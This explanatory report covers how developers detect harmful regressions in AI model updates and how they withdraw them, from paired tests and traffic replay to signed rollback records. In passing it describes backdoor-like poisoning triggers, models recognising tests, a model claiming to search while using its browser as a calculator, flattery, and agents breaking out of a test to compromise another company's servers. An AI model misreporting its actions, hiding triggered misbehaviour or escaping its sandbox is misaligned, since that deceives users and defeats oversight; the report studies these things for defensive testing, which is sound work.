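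*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can give almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions but many when the prompt format changes. The team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. The team then asked the same questions with an instruction to answer inside a template that looked like Python code. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

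In ordinary use, this regression would show only in aggregate behaviour. If 1 in 1,000 requests used such a template, and GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of those, this would add about 2 misaligned answers per 10,000 requests.

A non-technical topic can also be the trigger. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poison. A GPT-4o model trained with 20% poisoned recipes gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. Training on good examples afterwards didn't reliably solve the problem. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a question looked like code.

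A developer that suspects some of its training data is bad can add similar cues to its tests. This doesn't help with bad examples that entered the data unnoticed, which is probably how most developers would get them. These experiments deliberately use large amounts of bad data, so the rates in real updates may be far lower.

Even with the right request, a test can miss a harmful answer that the model gives only occasionally. If ten answers to one request are all harmless, the rate of harmful answers could still be up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed. The developer generates answers with a deliberately unsafe model, which produces harmful ones often, then weights each by how likely the tested model is to give it. It is hard to build an unsafe model that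 misbehaves in the same ways as the tested one.

A developer can also estimate how likely each request in a sample is to produce harm, then use the most dangerous requests to predict the worst among billions, as in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). This works best when future requests resemble past ones, but an update that adds a new ability may change what people ask for. The paper criticises the alternative of searching for the request most effective at causing harm, because the search may find one that no user would send, or miss harmful ones that users do send.

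Tests of agents that work for hours also cost more. Bhardwaj puts a complex run with a leading model at $5 to $15, so running each of two versions 2,300 times to test for one kind of harm would cost at least $23,000. A large developer can afford this for a major release, but perhaps not for every change to a system prompt.

Harm from long use and from interacting copies is the hardest to test for this way, because no single request triggers it. A developer can simulate two months of evening conversations or a warehouse full of updated robots, but the simulation will cover only the kinds of loneliness and the warehouse layouts that the developer thought to include.

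## Which tests and monitoring find a regression in aggregate behaviour?

Suppose a developer runs the old and new versions of a model on the same 1,000 test cases, and accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. That rise could mean that ten cases improved and none got worse, or that 50 improved and 40 got worse.

### Negative flips and McNemar's test

A negative flip is a test case that the old version handled correctly and the new version does not. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test cases. To calculate it, the developer sorts the cases by both results:

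| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

The negative flip rate here is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%.

McNemar's test estimates whether chance could explain the difference between the versions. It leaves out the 910 cases whose result stayed the same. If the versions are equally good, each of the other 90 is as likely to have got better as worse. A fair coin tossed 90 times gives a split at least as uneven as 50 to 40 about a third of the time, so these results are hardly any evidence that the new version is better.

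McNemar's test is paired, meaning both versions answer the same cases. If the versions answered separate sets of cases, the developer would need nearly twice as many per version for the same precision.

Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 cases are dangerous requests, and that the old version refused 95 of them. These 100 cases include 30 of the 40 negative flips but only 2 of the 50 improvements, so the new version refuses just 67. Thirty-two tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 30 to 2 less than once in a million attempts. The model has become less safe, although its average score rose. The developer therefore has to run the test separately on the safety cases. If the developer tests many categories, it also needs a stricter threshold for each, because some categories will look worse by chance.

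The term comes from research on image recognition. Yan and colleagues (2021) proposed training a new classifier to avoid mistakes on images the old one got right. Angioni and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to attacks, because an update can make a classifier harder to fool on average but easier to fool with some images the old version resisted. Their method, robustness-congruent training, tries to preserve that resistance.

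Language models have the same problem. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) cites a 2024 study of hosted models that detect toxic text, in which 10.9% of individual predictions got worse across updates. In 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved, some predictions that had been correct became wrong.

Mitra and Mahmud's own experiments changed the prompt instead of the model. In one, an automatically rewritten prompt corrected the answers to 8 of 49 legal questions but made 9 correct answers wrong, so the number of correct answers fell by only one despite 17 changes. The test sets were small, and some of the changes may be due to chance.

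They also found that the rewritten prompts gained an average of 7.9 percentage points on the examples used to choose them, but only 5.2 points on new ones. A developer that repeatedly fixes failures on the same regression tests will likewise get scores that are too high. It should keep some test cases hidden from the people and programs that improve the model.

### Telling real flips from chance

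A language model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so some negative flips appear without any update. Suppose the old version always gets 760 of the 1,000 cases right and 40 wrong, and gets each of the other 200 right 70% of the time. Its accuracy is 90%. If the developer runs this version twice, it will find about 42 negative flips and 42 improvements between the runs. The developer should therefore compare two runs of the old version first, to learn how many flips to expect from chance alone.

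To find out which cases really got worse, the developer has to run each one many times. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) did this for customers who move from one OpenAI model to the next. They sent 900 public test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, for a total of 135,000 responses. They counted a question as reliably worse if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test, adjusted for the number of questions, made chance an unlikely explanation. A fall from 45 correct answers out of 50 to 30 would probably qualify.

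| Change of model | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
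| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every change of model made responses to some questions reliably better and responses to others reliably worse. To check the method, Xu and Wu shuffled the responses between the two versions 1,000 times. In at least 95% of these shuffles, no question met the criteria, so chance explains few if any of the changes in the table.

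The size of one of the losses depends on the scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol did 3.9 points worse than GPT-5.5 at following instructions exactly, but only 0.04 points worse when the scoring program ignored small differences in format. A person might not care about those differences, but a robot's motor controller that expects the single word "STOP" might fail if the new model adds an explanation.

Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests that these models find hard, so the share of changed questions would probably be smaller on easier ones. None of the tests measured safety. Their method is also better at detecting large changes on particular questions than rare harm. If a model used to refuse a request 99.9% of the time and now refuses it 99% of the time, 50 runs of that request will hardly ever reveal the difference. To detect it, the developer has to test many different dangerous requests and combine the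 results.

### Altered inputs

Test cases take time to write, but a developer can create more from an existing one by altering it in a way that shouldn't change the answer. This is called metamorphic testing. If a spam filter blocks "Win a free iPhone now", it should also block the same message with "smartphone" instead of "iPhone". Other alterations should reverse the answer, such as adding "not" to a sentence.

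Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, built an automatic release gate that takes examples the old and new versions of a model both classify correctly, alters them, and compares how often each version still gives the expected answer. They tested it on four successive versions of a small text classifier: the original, a retrained one, a smaller one trained to imitate a larger model, and one quantised to 8 bits. In 81 comparisons, the program flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough under its rules to block the release. The version trained to imitate a larger model caused the most flags, and the quantised version caused one.

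In the most striking case, retraining a classifier raised its accuracy on a set of sentence pairs from 46% to 73%. But among the 7,513 examples that both versions got right, the share that passed a test with extra spaces inserted fell from 69% to 45%. The original classifier was not much better than guessing among the three labels, so its users might still have preferred the new one.

This pilot study tested an older, simpler kind of model than a chatbot. All 16 flags came from changes to spacing, capital letters or spelling, and none from changes to the meaning. The program flags any drop beyond a set threshold, so it could flag a chance difference in a small sample as a regression.

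The method is easy to apply to safety. A model that refuses a dangerous request should still refuse it when the request contains a typing error, is written in capital letters or is placed inside a template that looks like code. Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned answers when they used this kind of code-like template. A robot that stops for a person in a recorded scene should also stop in the mirror image of that scene.

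### Tests for agents and for customers

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, and a record of whether it succeeded leaves out most of them. Suppose an agent that handles refunds used to check each customer's identity before issuing a refund, and the new version skips this step. The new version still completes every test task, so the success rate stays the same.

Bhardwaj proposes summarising each run as a short list of numbers, a "behavioural fingerprint", that records details such as which tools the agent used and how its output was structured. A statistical test then compares the two versions' fingerprints. Bhardwaj reports that this detected 86% of changes in experiments where comparing success rates detected none. Sequential testing reduced the number of runs by 78%.

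These results come from the method's developer, Bhardwaj, and cover only three scenarios with five models. The 7,605 runs cost $227, or about 3 cents each, so the tasks were probably much simpler than those in the $5 to $15 runs he cites to explain why testing is expensive. He also claims savings of 100% for some tests because they analyse runs the operator has already recorded. This works if the new version produced the recordings, for example in a canary group, but recordings of the old version can't show how the new one will behave. A changed fingerprint may also be an improvement, so somebody has to look at what changed.

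Customers who use a model through its maker's service usually have less money for tests. Chishti and colleagues propose a separate limit for each kind of risk. For example, a company that uses a model to write software might require that over 95% of database code pass its tests, all structured data follow the required format, and no code violate its security rules. In their small trial with Claude models, the database and login code mostly stayed stable between versions, but the format of structured data often changed. One version wrapped its output in extra information, and another wrote JavaScript where the prompt asked for Python.

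Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition. They run each prompt three to five times. That is enough runs to notice a format that changes every time, but far too few to verify a limit of zero security violations, because five runs without a violation rule out only failure rates above about 45%.

### Drift statistics

A developer can also measure how much the model's behaviour has changed without deciding in advance which answers are correct. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple way to do this. They sort each response into a type, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. Their drift statistic is the probability that the two versions give different types of response to the same request:

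D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request drawn at random, and g is the type of response that each version gives. In practice the developer estimates D from a fixed set of test requests.

Suppose that in 1,000 requests, the new version answers 30 that the old one declined and declines 20 that the old one answered. D is then 50/1,000, or 5%. D would also be 5% if the numbers were reversed, although the new version would then answer 10 fewer requests than the old one instead of 10 more, which has the opposite effect on safety. Abbas and colleagues therefore use D only to find the requests that somebody should inspect.

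D also doesn't detect changes within a type. GPT-4o answered people's questions both before and after the flattering update, so D might have been close to zero. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend scoring the content of the answers as well. They present no experiment, and their formula doesn't account for random variation. A model that declines a borderline request half the time will differ from itself in half of repeated comparisons.

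Garcia-Lorite and Merino use the total variation distance, which compares the overall shares of each type of response instead of matching individual requests. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. In the example, the share of answers rises by 1 percentage point and the share of refusals falls by 1, so the distance is only 1%. Changes in opposite directions mostly cancel, so the developer would miss most of what D detects. But this distance is useful when the versions receive different requests, as in a canary test.

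Garcia-Lorite and Merino's distance doesn't show whether a change is good or bad either. They suggest that the developer list the undesirable responses and assign each a penalty. The average penalty then rises if harmful responses become more frequent, provided the sample is large enough to contain some.

### Replaying real conversations

All these comparisons depend on which requests the developer includes. Replaying recorded conversations makes the sample much more like real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how they did this at OpenAI:

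1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying information.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated search looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in these replies.
5. Another model checks the replies for known kinds, such as forbidden sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model.
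6. After the release, the researchers measure the same rates in real conversations and compare them with the forecast.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a test of replay on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was right 84% of the time about whether it would rise or fall. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, cover only forbidden content. On those categories, replay was right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%. Half of replay's forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate.

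The method did less well on GPT-5.4, where its forecasts were overall no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They were better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially. Those 11 are the categories that matter for a release, but the developer doesn't know beforehand which they are. Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions before looking at the results, but they used a version of the method that they had updated after GPT-5.4's release, so the test was not a pure forecast.

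The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while claiming to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. At the hosted assistant's 100 million responses a day, that would mean 35,200 cases a day instead of the expected 1,700.

Most of the large errors seem to come from differences between the replay system and the real service. Williams and colleagues found this by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where a perfect replay should give the real rate. Without these differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An operator could also replay the old version and compare the two replays, so that an error affecting both versions equally would matter less.

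Replay has an advantage over most prepared tests because the model is less likely to recognise it as a test and behave unusually well. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed ones and 5.4% of real ones as tests. It gave the same label to almost all of the traditional coding tests.

Agents are harder to replay, because repeating their actions could send an email or change a file a second time. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools, using the original run, a copy of the files and a database of earlier tool responses. When the model had these resources, a program designed to detect simulated runs failed to identify them 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the model lacked these resources, the program failed only 11.6% of the time.

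Outsiders can try a weaker form of replay with public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) argue that governments and independent researchers need ways to evaluate models under realistic conditions. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data.

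OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The forecasts cover only the next reply, so they miss harm that builds up over weeks. They also leave out business customers, programmers who use the API, and conversations with attached files.

### Checking the live service

Replay uses a copy of the service, so it can't reveal that some customers' requests are going to the wrong server. Test requests sent directly to each type of server quickly expose a missing safety rule, but they can't reveal misrouting either. The operator therefore also has to send test requests by the same route as customers' requests. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, about 18 of every 2,300 test requests sent this way will too.

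The operator can send the same requests every day and use McNemar's test to compare the results with those from the week before. Requests copied from real use, with private details removed, are probably best because the model is less likely to treat them as tests.

A classifier can estimate how often real responses are harmful, but the operator needs people to measure its errors. Reviewers can find false alarms fairly easily by reading flagged responses, but the harmful responses the classifier misses are much harder to find. If 2 in 10,000 responses are harmful and the classifier catches 90% of them, a reviewer would have to read about 50,000 unflagged responses to find one it missed.

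A method that takes less work is to mix known harmful answers, written in the new version's style, into the responses that the classifier checks. If the classifier catches 180 out of 200 harmful answers from the old version but only 140 out of 200 from the new one, it will make the new version look safer than it is. Reviewers can also concentrate on responses that the classifier almost flagged. They shouldn't know which version produced a response, because they may judge a new model more harshly or more kindly.

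### Keeping a control group on the old version

Even accurate rates can mislead an operator that compares this month with last month. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while one version was in service than from one version to the next. Changes to the system prompt during that time may explain part of this, and people also ask different things at different times of the year.

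The operator can avoid this problem by leaving a small, randomly chosen group on the old version for several months after everyone else has the new one. This is a canary test in reverse, and it can run much longer because most people already have the improvements.

To detect harm from long use, the operator could ask people in both groups every month how often they see friends. About 1,600 answers from each group would be enough to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. The result would still be uncertain if the people harmed most stopped answering, or if many people in one group left the service.

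For robots that affect one another, the control group should consist of whole warehouses, for the same reason as a canary group.

To maintain a control group, the operator has to keep the old version running, and the people in the group go without the update's improvements. If the update fixes a serious safety fault, nobody should stay on the old version just for a comparison. For an update that only changes the model's tone or adds abilities, a control group of 1% seems well worth having.

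### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Operators often can't let their staff read users' conversations freely. In December 2024, Anthropic presented Clio, a system that addresses this problem. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and Clio groups similar summaries and describes each group. It drops groups that are too small, since these could identify particular people. Analysts see only the descriptions and the size of each group.

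An operator could run such a system on two versions of a model and compare the groups. The operator might find that conversations in which the model encourages someone to stop taking medicine rose from 0.02% of the total with the old version to 0.05% with the new one, even if nobody had thought to test for this. But the rule that protects privacy also hides rare harm. If only three people received instructions for a dangerous weapon, their conversations might not form a group large enough to appear.

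*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes another way to find faults that nobody anticipated. A reasoning model examines how users respond to an answer to work out whether the deployed model did something wrong, and what. If a user replies "I never asked you to delete that", the problem is fairly clear. The method should work less well for flattery, because the user may reply with thanks.

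### User reports as evidence

Users' complaints exposed the faults in Claude and in Tesla's cars that the developers' own tests had missed. But users also often complain that a model has become worse even when nobody has confirmed a fault, as some did after GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026.

Chance alone can produce many sincere complaints. Suppose the hosted assistant has 5 million users, each of whom gets 20 answers a day, and 5% of all answers are bad. On any day, about 80,000 people will get at least four bad answers, even if the model hasn't changed. Just after a launch, they may well blame the new version. People also tend to try harder tasks as they get used to a model. Once they have read that it has become worse, they may notice mistakes they would have ignored.

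The operator still shouldn't dismiss complaints. If the share of bad answers rises from 5% to 6%, the number of people who get at least four in a day rises to about 145,000. A small decline in quality can therefore cause a large rise in complaints, although a popular social media post can also cause one.

A control group on the old version helps to show whether the new version is causing a rise in complaints, as long as users don't know which version they have. If complaints rise equally in both groups, the new version is probably not the cause, although a fault in the servers that both versions share could be. If they rise only among people with the new version, the operator has good evidence of a regression, even before it knows what the fault is.

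If the operator has recorded which package and settings produced an answer, it can also check a single complaint about that answer. With the user's permission, it sends the same conversation to the old and new versions 50 times each. If the old version gives a bad answer twice and the new one 20 times, the complaint was justified, and the operator has a new test case for later updates.

Users are a poor source of evidence about harm that they like, don't notice or don't suffer themselves. For example, if a robot nearly hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian may not know whom to tell.

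### Which method finds which regression

A regression that makes many copies of the model fail at once is the hardest to find in advance. If a rare date triggers the failure, every method here will miss it unless the developer runs its tests with the clock set ahead.

| Method | What it can find | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paired tests | Losses in one category that the average hides | Harm in situations without a test case |
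| Altered inputs | Safety that depends on exact wording or format | Faults unrelated to the alterations |
| Drift statistics | A shift from refusing to answering, or the reverse | A slight shift within every answer, such as more flattery |
| Traffic replay | More frequent harm, down to about 1 case in 200,000 messages; slight shifts in every reply, if the developer measures them | Harm from long use or from interacting copies |
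| Tests on live servers | Faults that affect only one route or type of server | Harm that depends on unusual requests from users |
| Classifier with human audit | More frequent harm in real use, including in one group of users or devices | Harm of a kind that the classifier doesn't recognise |
| Control group on the old version | Harm from long use; harm from interacting copies, if whole sites stay on the old version | Very rare harm |
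| Summaries that protect privacy | Unexpected problems that affect many people | Harm that affects only a few |
| User reports | Obvious faults, including ones that nobody thought to test | Harm that users like, don't notice or don't suffer themselves |

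## How is an update withdrawn, and what cannot be undone?

Suppose monitoring shows that robots running version 13 of the package fail to stop for people more often than they did on version 12. The operator wants version 12 back on all 10,000 robots. But the maker built the robots to reject old versions, so the robots need a way to distinguish an authorized rollback from a rollback attack.

### A new record for an old package

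In TUF, version numbers belong to the signed records, not to the packages. A robot rejects a targets list with a lower number than its current one, but The Update Framework doesn't require it to compare the ages of the packages on the lists. The maker can therefore sign a new list, with a higher number, that points to the old package. If list 57 offers version 13, the rollback works like this:

1. The maker replaces version 13 with version 12, using version 12's original size and hashes, and numbers the new list 58.
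2. The holders of the targets keys sign list 58.
3. The maker signs a new snapshot that includes list 58, and a new timestamp for that snapshot.
4. At its next check, each robot sees that 58 is higher than 57 and installs version 12. If version 12 is still in its other storage slot, it has nothing to download.

An attacker might instead resend list 56, which also offered version 12. The robots reject it because 56 is lower than 57. List 58 offers the same weights, but only the holders of the current keys can sign it.

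The robot's installer may still block a return to the old version. TUF lets a maker add a package's version number to its entry in the list, but leaves the use of that number up to the installer. If the installer refuses any package with a lower number than the installed one, it will refuse version 12 even though all the records are valid. The layered checker that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested has a rule of this kind. Under such a rule, the maker has to release the old weights again as version 14. The weight files' hashes don't change, so a robot that still has the files needs only a new manifest.

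### The minimum version and the preferred version

Under Uptane, a vehicle accepts an image only if its release counter is at least as high as the previous image's. This guards against an attacker who has stolen the director's online keys, because changing a counter requires the image repository's offline keys.

Uptane's documents differ on when to raise the counter. The Uptane standard describes a counter that goes up with every new version. For manufacturers that may need to roll back, the preferred option in Uptane's deployment guidance is to raise the counter only when a vehicle must never go back to the older images. The guidance advises against leaving the counter unchanged forever, since someone who stole the director's keys could then install any old image. The table applies the first two rules to the robots.

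| Package | Reason for release | Counter raised every time | Counter raised only when necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 11 | Has a flaw that lets an outsider take control | 11 | 4 |
| Version 12 | Fixes the flaw | 12 | 5 |
| Version 13 | Adds new abilities | 13 | 5 |

If the maker raises the counter with every update, it can't return to version 12 until the holders of the offline keys sign a new record that gives version 12 a higher counter, which could take a while on a Sunday night. If the maker raises the counter only when necessary, the director can assign version 12 immediately, but still can't send any robot back to version 11.

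With the second rule, the counter works as a minimum secure version, separate from the preferred version that the director currently assigns. The preferred version can go down as well as up, but the minimum should only go up, and only when older packages have become too dangerous to use. If a robot uses one number for both, every release prevents it from returning to an earlier version.

Passing the health check after installation is not a good enough reason to raise the minimum version, because the operator may need version 12 again weeks later. The maker should raise the minimum with a separate signed instruction once the newer version has worked reliably in use.

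After the rollback, the minimum version must allow version 12, so it also allows version 13, and someone with the director's keys could assign version 13 again. The maker should also delete version 13 from the image repository's list, because robots that do full verification refuse images that aren't on it. This requires the offline keys, but it can wait until Monday.

#### Counters in hardware

Some chips store the minimum version in fuses, which the chip can blow but never restore. When the machine starts, it compares the version number in its signed software with the number of blown fuses. This protects against an attacker who restores an old copy of the disk, including its old record of version numbers.

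No signature can lower such a counter. A maker that raises it too early has to rebuild and re-sign the old software with a higher number. The chip also has a limited number of fuses. Hardware counters usually cover the start-up program and operating system, which makes sense because these change less often than a model. A maker that tied the counter to every model release would be unable to roll back and would eventually run out of fuses.

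### Choosing how to withdraw an update

Rollback is only one way to limit the harm from a bad update. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five kinds of restriction that a developer can apply after release: blocking certain users, limiting how often people use the model, restricting its capabilities, forbidding some uses and shutting it down. The table lists these with the ways to restore an old version. Its times are rough estimates for the two example fleets.

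| Option | Hosted assistant | Robots | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt or a filter | Minutes to hours | When each robot next connects | May remove only part of the fault |
| Disable a function or limit its use | Minutes | When each robot next connects | Also affects people who use it safely |
| Block some users | Minutes | Seldom useful | The operator must be able to tell users apart |
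| Route traffic to the old version | Minutes if enough old servers are running, otherwise up to a day | Not possible if the model runs on the robot | Needs spare servers |
| Reinstall the old version | Hours | A restart if it is in the other slot, otherwise a 43-minute download | Takes several nights to reach the last robots |
| Suspend the service | Minutes | When each robot next connects | Everyone loses the service |

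The operator can use a quick measure first and a thorough one later, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Suppose version 13 causes 10 extra incidents a day, and the rollback can't start until the robots finish work in the evening. If the operator immediately lowers the speed limit on the 9,000 of 10,000 robots that are online, and this prevents 80% of the incidents on those robots, about 3 extra incidents will happen that day instead of 10.

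O'Brien and colleagues illustrate a narrow restriction with an invented case. A company raises the number of requests customers can make per hour, which makes it practical to run the model as an agent for long periods. Journalists then discover that people are using these agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit but exempts customers it had approved beforehand, such as emergency services. It also contacts safety-critical customers it had not approved and helps them switch to other systems. The company can do this quickly because it already has a plan for this kind of incident and a list of exempt customers.

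*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that four vendors only partly provide documented procedures for slowing down access, suspending a customer, retiring a model version with notice and closing the whole platform in a catastrophe.

Anyone who can send a false emergency stop command can halt 10,000 robots at once, so these commands need signatures and expiry dates as much as update packages do.

### What must be ready beforehand

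To withdraw an update, the operator needs the complete old package, including its prompt, tokeniser and filters, as well as the serving code that ran it. The Uptane standard advises a controller with little storage to save its working image elsewhere before overwriting it. The deployment guidance recommends regularly copying every file and its hash to a separate offline system. An operator that deletes old packages to save space should first check that nothing still depends on them.

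The parts of an update also have to be rolled back together. *Update Rollback*, the documentation of an update service from Foundries.io, describes a device whose operating system and applications share one version number. If either fails to install, the device returns both to the previous version. The same rule would suit a model and its prompt. If the model is returned to version 12 but the prompt stays at version 13, the prompt may mention a tool that the older model was not trained to use, and the model may try to use it and fail.

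Hosted models need spare computing capacity too. Suppose the assistant runs on 1,000 servers, and 20 of them still have the old version. To roll back without interrupting the service, the operator reloads the other 980 in groups of 50. If each group takes half an hour, the rollback takes 10 hours. A second set of 1,000 servers would reduce this to minutes but double the cost. A reasonable compromise is to keep the old version running on many servers for the first few days, when a rollback is most likely, and on fewer afterwards.

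Finally, someone has to test the rollback procedure. Version 13 may have saved its maps or memories in a format that version 12 can't read, and testing only the update from 12 to 13 won't reveal this. During the canary stage, the operator could return 10 of the 100 canary robots to version 12 and check that they still work.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a safety requirement that a deployment must never depend on anything that prevents a safe rollback or shutdown. If it does, the AI system must not continue with safety-relevant actions until safe rollback or shutdown is possible again. If the failure has already caused losses, the operator must stop the system by other means, such as cutting its network connection or revoking its passwords and access keys. This strict rule would halt a robot that is working well if its backup copy were damaged,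 but the inconvenience may be worthwhile for machines that can injure people.

### When the old version is unsafe too

Rolling back makes sense only if the old version is safer. Suppose instead that version 12 causes 10 incidents a day because it sometimes fails to recognise children. Version 13 fixes this, but has a new fault that causes 3 incidents a day. A corrected version 14 will take two weeks. Going back to version 12 would lead to about 140 incidents in that time, and staying on version 13 to about 42. If a lower speed limit halves the number, staying on version 13 leads to about 21. The operator should therefore keep version 13, slow the robots down and release the correction as soon as it is ready. Engineers call this fixing forward. (If version 13's incidents are much more serious, the answer may be different.)

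An old version can also become more dangerous after its replacement comes out, because attackers can compare the two to find out which security flaw the newer one fixes. The Uptane standard lists this among attackers' possible goals. An operator that returns to the old version brings back a flaw that attackers may already know how to use.

Sometimes the maker can combine the old weights with the corrected code. This removes both the new model's fault and the old program's security flaw. But nobody has tested that combination, so it has to pass the release gates like any other update.

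Fixing forward also carries a risk that a rollback mostly avoids, because engineers write the correction under pressure and it may contain a new fault. Waymo tried to fix its school bus fault this way, but incidents continued after every car had the correction. If both versions are too dangerous to run and no quick restriction helps, the operator has to suspend the service until it has a safe version.

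### What remains after a rollback

A rollback changes what the model does next, but not what it has already done. An assistant with access to a user's accounts may have sent emails, deleted files or paid bills. Its actions can also affect computers that belong to someone else. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test in July 2026 and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Restoring an earlier model at OpenAI would not have repaired anything at Hugging Face. The operator therefore needs a record of which version took which action, so that it can warn the people affected and help them repair the damage.

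A fault can continue to affect users after a rollback through text that the faulty version saved. For example, a flattering version of the assistant might save a note that a user's plan to leave their job is brilliant. After the rollback, the restored version reads this note at the start of every conversation and may treat it as a fact. The same can happen in a long conversation, where the restored version continues from answers that the faulty one wrote. The operator can look for notes that the faulty version saved, but deleting them all would also remove things the user wanted the assistant to remember.

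The faulty version's answers may also end up in training data. At 100 million answers a day, a version in service for five days produces 500 million. If users rate one in a thousand, the developer has 500,000 ratings. Ratings from people who enjoyed the flattery could teach the next model to flatter. The developer can leave these examples out if it recorded which version produced each answer.

Customers may have adapted their software to the new version. If version 13 of a hosted model returned data in a different format, a customer may have rewritten the program that reads it, and the rollback then breaks that program a second time. The operator should warn such customers, and perhaps let those who are not at risk keep the new version a little longer.

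Some machines never receive the notice withdrawing an update. The Uptane standard notes that vehicles can be offline for long periods and miss required updates. A robot that spends six months in storage will still have version 13 when someone switches it on. The maker can require a robot with expired update records to check for new records before it starts work.

### Published and stolen weights

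None of these methods works on weights that other people hold. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because the restrictions are largely unenforceable. A copy of the weights runs without contacting the developer. If the developer deletes the files from a public hub, other people's copies remain. If it revokes the signing key, machines that check the key will reject the model, but their owners can turn the check off. Owners can also fine-tune the model until its safeguards are gone.

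The developer can urge people to switch to a safer version and ask hosting companies to stop serving the old one. These steps help with people who want a safe model, but they don't stop those who want the old version because it is dangerous, or a thief whom the developer can't identify.

Encryption can sometimes give the developer limited control over a model running on customers' hardware. If the hardware needs a new key from the developer every week, the developer can stop the model by withholding the next key. This works only while the hardware keeps the weights secret. If one person extracts and publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without a key. The scheme also lets the developer switch off a customer's model, which a hospital or an army may not accept.

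A developer can't take back weights once it has published them. It can first offer the model through its own servers for some months, while it can still withdraw the model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep control over access to their most capable models, and take particular care when partners have the weights. Open weights also benefit outsiders, who can study the model and can't have it taken away. But a fault that appears only across many responses may not be discovered until long after publication.

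### GPT-4o's removal and return

Withdrawing a model can upset users even when its replacement is better in most ways. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, along with the menu for choosing a model. Users complained that GPT-5 sounded sterile and gave short, dry answers. Some grieved for GPT-4o, which they had considered a friend, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said problems with the launch had also made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

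OpenAI soon let Plus subscribers choose GPT-4o again. Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to the new model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company used this feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more control over tone.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it kept to the plan. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but that was probably a lot of people, since 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025 would be 500,000. GPT-4o stayed available to software developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

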